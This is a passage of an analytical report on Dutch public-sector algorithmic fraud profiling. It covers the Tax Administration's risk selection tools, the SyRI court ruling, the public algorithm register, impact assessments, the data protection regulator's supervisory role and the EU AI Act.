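The annexes also place the burden of proving the efficiency argument on the Tax Administration, which must be able to show that profiling helps it find more violations than random samples alone would. The regulator recommends running a random sample alongside each algorithm to check whether the algorithm selects some group too often. Under these conditions, the case for profiling relies partly on random sampling, which is also an alternative to it.

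The ministry did not contest the findings. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), a note of 2 September to the state secretary, officials summarised the regulator's conclusion that nobody could establish from the available information whether the Tax Administration complied with the privacy rules on automated decisions. Their draft reply to parliament promised the plan by 1 December and welcomed the regulator's guidance.

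The Tax Administration submitted its plan on time. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called it a "solid basis" for improvement in a letter of 23 February, *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), and acknowledged that the Tax Administration needs automated risk selection. Under the plan, teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise will test all the tools. The Tax Administration aims to finish testing the riskiest ones by 31 December 2026 and repair any defects afterwards. The regulator has so far chosen to advise, but it warned that delay can lead to heavier enforcement. Until the repairs are done, the Tax Administration can keep using tools it has not yet shown to be lawful, which a ban with a burden of proof would prevent.

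### The ruling on VAT returns

One of the Tax Administration's models, "OB Negatief" (VAT Negative), has survived a challenge in court. It selects VAT returns for checks. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, the Tax Administration switched it off as a precaution on 20 January 2021, five days after the cabinet resigned, because it might not comply with European privacy law. Two other VAT models were switched off the same day.

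The District Court of The Hague has since ruled that the Tax Administration lawfully used OB Negatief to select a company for an audit. VATupdate's March 2026 summary, *Court Upholds VAT Assessments and Lawfulness of Risk Selection Model*, reports that the court found sufficient legal basis and human oversight. The court rejected the company's claim of discrimination and upheld additional assessments for 2018 to 2022, along with penalties. VATupdate also reports that the Tax Administration has argued that the model only preselects cases for human review and uses only ordinary business data.

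The ruling counts against the view that risk profiling is unlawful in itself. It doesn't conflict with the regulator's letter, because the court decided one company's appeal over one model, while the regulator asked whether the Tax Administration could justify more than 100. OB Negatief is also among the easier tools to defend, if the Tax Administration described it correctly. A ruling on business data in VAT returns is weak evidence about tools that select private individuals partly by age or marital status.

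## Whether transparency, registers and supervision protect people

The best-known Dutch ruling on the profiling of private individuals is *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). In this judgment of 5 February, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked government databases to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The judges objected mainly to the system's secrecy. Since then the government has opened a public register of algorithms, promoted human rights impact assessments and given the Data Protection Authority a role in supervising algorithms. How well these measures protect people depends largely on whether someone whom an algorithm wrongly selects can find out and do something about it.

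### How SyRI flagged people

For each SyRI project, two or more agencies, such as a municipality and the Tax Administration, formed an alliance and asked the minister of social affairs to run an analysis. They could link up to 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts and benefits.

A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It then compared the coded records with a risk model, which awarded points for each indicator of possible fraud, with more points for less probable indicators. If a record's total reached a fixed cut-off, the foundation decoded the record and passed it to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate. The analysts looked for false hits and decided who was worth investigating, and the minister sent the agencies a "risk report" on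 each of those people.

One of the State's examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as a married person. Suppose this contradiction was worth five points, having several lock-up garages was worth three, and the cut-off was seven. Someone with both would score eight and be referred to the analysts. The contradiction is a good reason for a check because one of the two records is probably wrong, but having several garages is just unusual, which is weak evidence of fraud. The State told the court that the inspectorate had validated the model, but it didn't show how.

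A risk report could stay on file for two years. Nobody had to tell the person it concerned. That person would find out only by asking to see the register of reports or when an investigation began. The State had used SyRI only in what officials regarded as problem districts. Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not detected a single fraudster.

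### The Hague judgment

The claimants included Privacy First, the human rights lawyers of the NJCM, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, an organisation of psychotherapists' practices, the National Clients' Council and the writers Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. The trade union FNV joined them later. Bits of Freedom is not on Privacy First's list of claimants, but its awards drew attention to the system. According to Bits of Freedom's *Big Brother Awards*, SyRI won the Expert Prize for 2019, about two months after Austin became director. Austin does not appear to have published anything on the court case.

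Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only on a legal basis and only as far as necessary for a legitimate aim. The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and it did not require the State to prove in advance that SyRI worked. The Data Protection Authority now holds the Tax Administration to a higher standard on this point.

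The State lost because the law did not fairly balance fighting fraud against protecting privacy. The State had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or tell whether the model singled out people with low incomes or an immigrant background. They found a risk of discrimination, but did not find that SyRI had discriminated. They also found that nobody could verify whether the State had dealt with that risk, and that the law offered no other safeguard to make up for the secrecy. Bits of Freedom later made a very similar argument about the burden of proof.

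The judges also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use, finding it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that agencies could not put into it. Each agency decided for itself whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the whole combination beforehand. The court found the stated purposes specific enough in themselves, but not enough of a limit when agencies could use so much data without an independent review. Legal scholars who summarised their analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, simplify this a little too much when they write that the purposes were not clear and specific enough.

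### What the ruling left open

The Hague District Court's SyRI judgment was narrower than Privacy First reported. Privacy First said the government had to stop profiling citizens with large-scale data analysis to detect social security fraud, but the court wrote that using risk profiles does not in itself violate Article 8. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had exchanged limited data and used objective criteria. The court did not decide whether SyRI broke the European privacy rules on automated decisions, and it left in place the general legal basis for agencies to share data to fight fraud. Scholars writing for the IAPP concluded that the judgment's immediate effects were limited and that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more open about it.

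People whom SyRI had already flagged gained little from the ruling. The court refused to order the State to destroy the data it had collected. It also refused to order disclosure of the risk models from two past projects, and pointed to a separate administrative procedure for that. The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal, according to a case summary by ESCR-Net (2020), a network of human rights organisations.

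In December 2020, the lower house passed the Data Processing by Partnerships Act, a data-sharing bill that critics saw as a successor to SyRI. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* gives its nickname as "Super-SyRI". The bill allowed private parties to share data with government agencies, and openDemocracy's *Government algorithms are out of control and ruin lives* argued that its profiling powers exceeded SyRI's. The Senate passed it in June 2024, and it took effect in 2025. The SyRI ruling did not prevent this because the judges had objected to missing safeguards, not to linking data as such. A court would have to judge the new law's safeguards separately.

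### The algorithm register

Parliament asked for a public register of government algorithms on 19 January 2021, four days after the cabinet resigned. The government opened one in December 2022 with just over a hundred algorithms. It held just over two hundred by early November 2023, according to Amnesty International's *Algoritmebeleid kan nieuw toeslagenschandaal niet voorkomen* (2023). The register has grown since, and the Tax Administration alone has more than forty entries.

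An entry describes what the algorithm does, whether it is in use, whether the organisation considers it "impactful" and which impact assessments exist. It also has a field for the reasons for and against using the algorithm. One entry on the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration's page describes a module that decides whether officials need to look at an income tax return, based on possible risks in the return. Another describes a program that picks 3,600 small and medium-sized businesses at random for an audit of their books. A third describes software that helps staff answer social media messages.

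The Tax Administration leaves algorithms taken literally from the law out of the algorithm register, such as those that calculate how much tax someone owes. In 2023 the cabinet also planned to exempt criminal investigation, law enforcement, defence and intelligence from registration. Amnesty objected that mistakes in those fields can do people the most harm.

Registration was voluntary in 2023, although parliament had voted to make it compulsory. The government then promised to make it compulsory before the end of 2025. It probably missed that date, since Bagchi's study for Bits of Freedom still recommended compulsory registration of high-impact municipal algorithms in November 2025.

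The official argument for the register is that transparency helps prevent discrimination and arbitrary treatment. This argument has some merit. If a public entry in 2013 had listed "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a factor in the risk classification model, journalists and campaigners could have objected years before the regulator investigated.

But this only works if the entries are informative, and many are not. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) describes an audit of 37 entries from ten central government organisations. The auditors found that two thirds of the entries left the impact assessment field empty, and thought that a third of the entries were too hard for outsiders to follow. In the considerations field, the organisations listed almost only advantages. Five of the ten had no procedure for registering algorithms they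 bought from suppliers.

The Tax Administration does worse than average. Of its 41 most recently updated entries, the latest from October 2025, 40 have an empty field for impact assessments. An empty field can mean that nobody made an assessment or that nobody reported it. The first explanation is often likely here, because the regulator found few assessments for the Tax Administration's selection tools.

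### Why disclosure is not a remedy

Even a complete register entry describes only the algorithm. A parent in the childcare benefits scandal could have read that the Tax Administration used a risk model without learning whether the model had selected her application, or why. Amnesty points out that selecting someone for a check is often not a formal decision, so the person may never hear about it and has nothing to appeal. According to openDemocracy's article, people harmed by technology need to be able to seek redress directly.

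In its 2023 paper to the regulator, Bits of Freedom wrote that people often suspect something is wrong but cannot prove it, and that they cannot challenge a decision in court without meaningful information about how the agency reached it. On this view, people need transparency to get a remedy, but transparency is not itself a remedy.

An explanation addressed to the person affected would be more useful than a register entry. If the Tax Administration had told a parent that her stated childcare hours differed from the provider's figure, she could have corrected the mistake or shown that there was none. Parents who asked for their files instead got pages of blacked-out text. In the SyRI case, the State worried that people would adapt to a published model. That worry is weaker here, because a letter sent after a check reveals one reason to one person rather than every criterion to the public.

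### Impact assessments

A human rights impact assessment could prevent harm before an algorithm has selected anyone. The interior ministry commissioned a standard assessment, the IAMA, in 2021. In March 2022 parliament voted to make it compulsory before the government uses an algorithm to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and asked the government to publish the results. By November 2023 the cabinet had not done this and seemed to be waiting for the European Union's AI Act.

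Amnesty International correctly concluded that none of the government's new instruments was binding, including the register and the impact assessment. Its claim that the policy therefore could not prevent another benefits scandal needs qualification. A compulsory assessment would probably have caught the citizenship factor in the risk classification model, but it would have caught the all-or-nothing repayment rule only if the reviewers had also looked at what happened to families after the model selected them.

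An assessment can also be too general. The State had made one data protection impact assessment for the whole SyRI law, before the current European privacy rules applied. The court did not accept that this made assessments of the separate projects unnecessary. Human Rights Watch welcomed the court's position in *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* because each project adapted SyRI to its own purpose.

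Voluntary guidance has had little effect so far. In a second audit that Gemeente.nu describes, six of eight central government organisations were largely unaware of the Algorithm Framework, the government's guide to the rules for algorithms. Only three could largely show that the algorithm under review complied with privacy law.

### What Bits of Freedom wants from a supervisor

Before the March 2021 election, Bits of Freedom, Amnesty and others persuaded nine coalition and opposition parties to sign a pact. Its central promises were supervision of algorithms and compulsory human rights impact assessments. The coalition agreement included both. In January 2023 the government launched the algorithm supervisor as a new department of the Data Protection Authority.

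Bits of Freedom was pleased about this but disliked how the regulator interpreted the role. Its February 2023 newsletter, the first in the series the organisation presents as Austin's, listed the department's tasks, including identifying risks across sectors, sharing knowledge and contributing to common standards. The list did not include handling complaints or enforcing the law. Bits of Freedom asked in the newsletter, "If citizens cannot turn to the supervisor, who is the supervisor for?"

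The criticism is fair for the new department, but the regulator as a whole can still receive complaints about personal data and impose fines, as it did on the Tax Administration in 2021. However, someone who suspects an algorithm has treated them unfairly may not know which personal data it used, or whether privacy law is the right basis for a complaint.

Nadia Benaissa of Bits of Freedom turned the criticism into three demands in a paper for a meeting with the regulator on 3 July 2023. People affected by algorithms should be able to bring complaints to the supervisor. The supervisor should enforce transparency so that it can check whether algorithms are lawful. It should also actively hold organisations to account and fine those that cannot show they obey the law. Benaissa thought the department could not really be called an algorithm supervisor without further powers. Amnesty called the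 department a "paper tiger" that November. The department itself had reported in July that the country lacked mature, binding instruments for controlling risky algorithms.

### The "consultant" charge

Bits of Freedom's criticism became sharper after the regulator's August 2025 letter about the Tax Administration's selection tools. Its unsigned article of 30 October, *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), complained that the regulator had asked for a plan almost apologetically, acknowledging that this was an "extensive task", when the Tax Administration should have done the work before it used the tools. The article also said that the regulator had found half of the algorithms discriminatory, which goes further than the letter.

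The regulator's reasons are clearest in its later letters. It accepts that the Tax Administration needs automated risk selection, and it can still enforce more heavily. Advice can also solve problems that a penalty cannot, such as the lack of data on ethnic origin needed to test tools for bias. Monterie (2026) reports in *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* that the regulator has told the finance ministry that the Tax Administration may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data to check for discrimination.

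A fine might not have protected taxpayers better. When the regulator fined the Tax Administration over the risk classification model, the model had been out of use for more than a year, and the money only moved from one part of the state to another. An order to suspend the riskiest tools until the Tax Administration had tested them would have helped people immediately. European privacy law lets regulators order this, and the Tax Administration could have used random sampling in the meantime, though it would have found fewer errors. Bits of Freedom is therefore right that the regulator's response was mild, even if most of the tools turn out to be defensible.

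Active supervision also needs staff. Monterie (2026) reports in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* that the regulator's budget will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million. The second parliamentary inquiry had recommended €100 million.

### The AI Act

The AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory, but not yet. Its bans on certain practices, including "social scoring", have applied since February 2025. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Since August 2026 public bodies have also had to disclose some uses of AI, such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. Neither the bans nor the disclosure rules require an agency to assess an ordinary fraud model before using it.

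That duty is part of the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Union has postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. From then on, Monterie reports in *AP waarschuwt* (2026), public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They must examine how the system could affect people and what they can do about it, then report to the supervisor. The Data Protection Authority is due to supervise most high-risk systems and has started a pilot in which organisations can practise and get feedback.

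The government may have narrowed the duty to assess algorithms, as well as delayed it, by waiting for the AI Act. Parliament's 2022 motion covered any algorithm used to evaluate people, but the Act covers only AI systems, which generally don't include software that just follows rules written by people. Few of the Tax Administration's selection tools involved machine learning, so many may fall outside the Act. The student grants agency's discriminatory profile might not have needed an assessment either.
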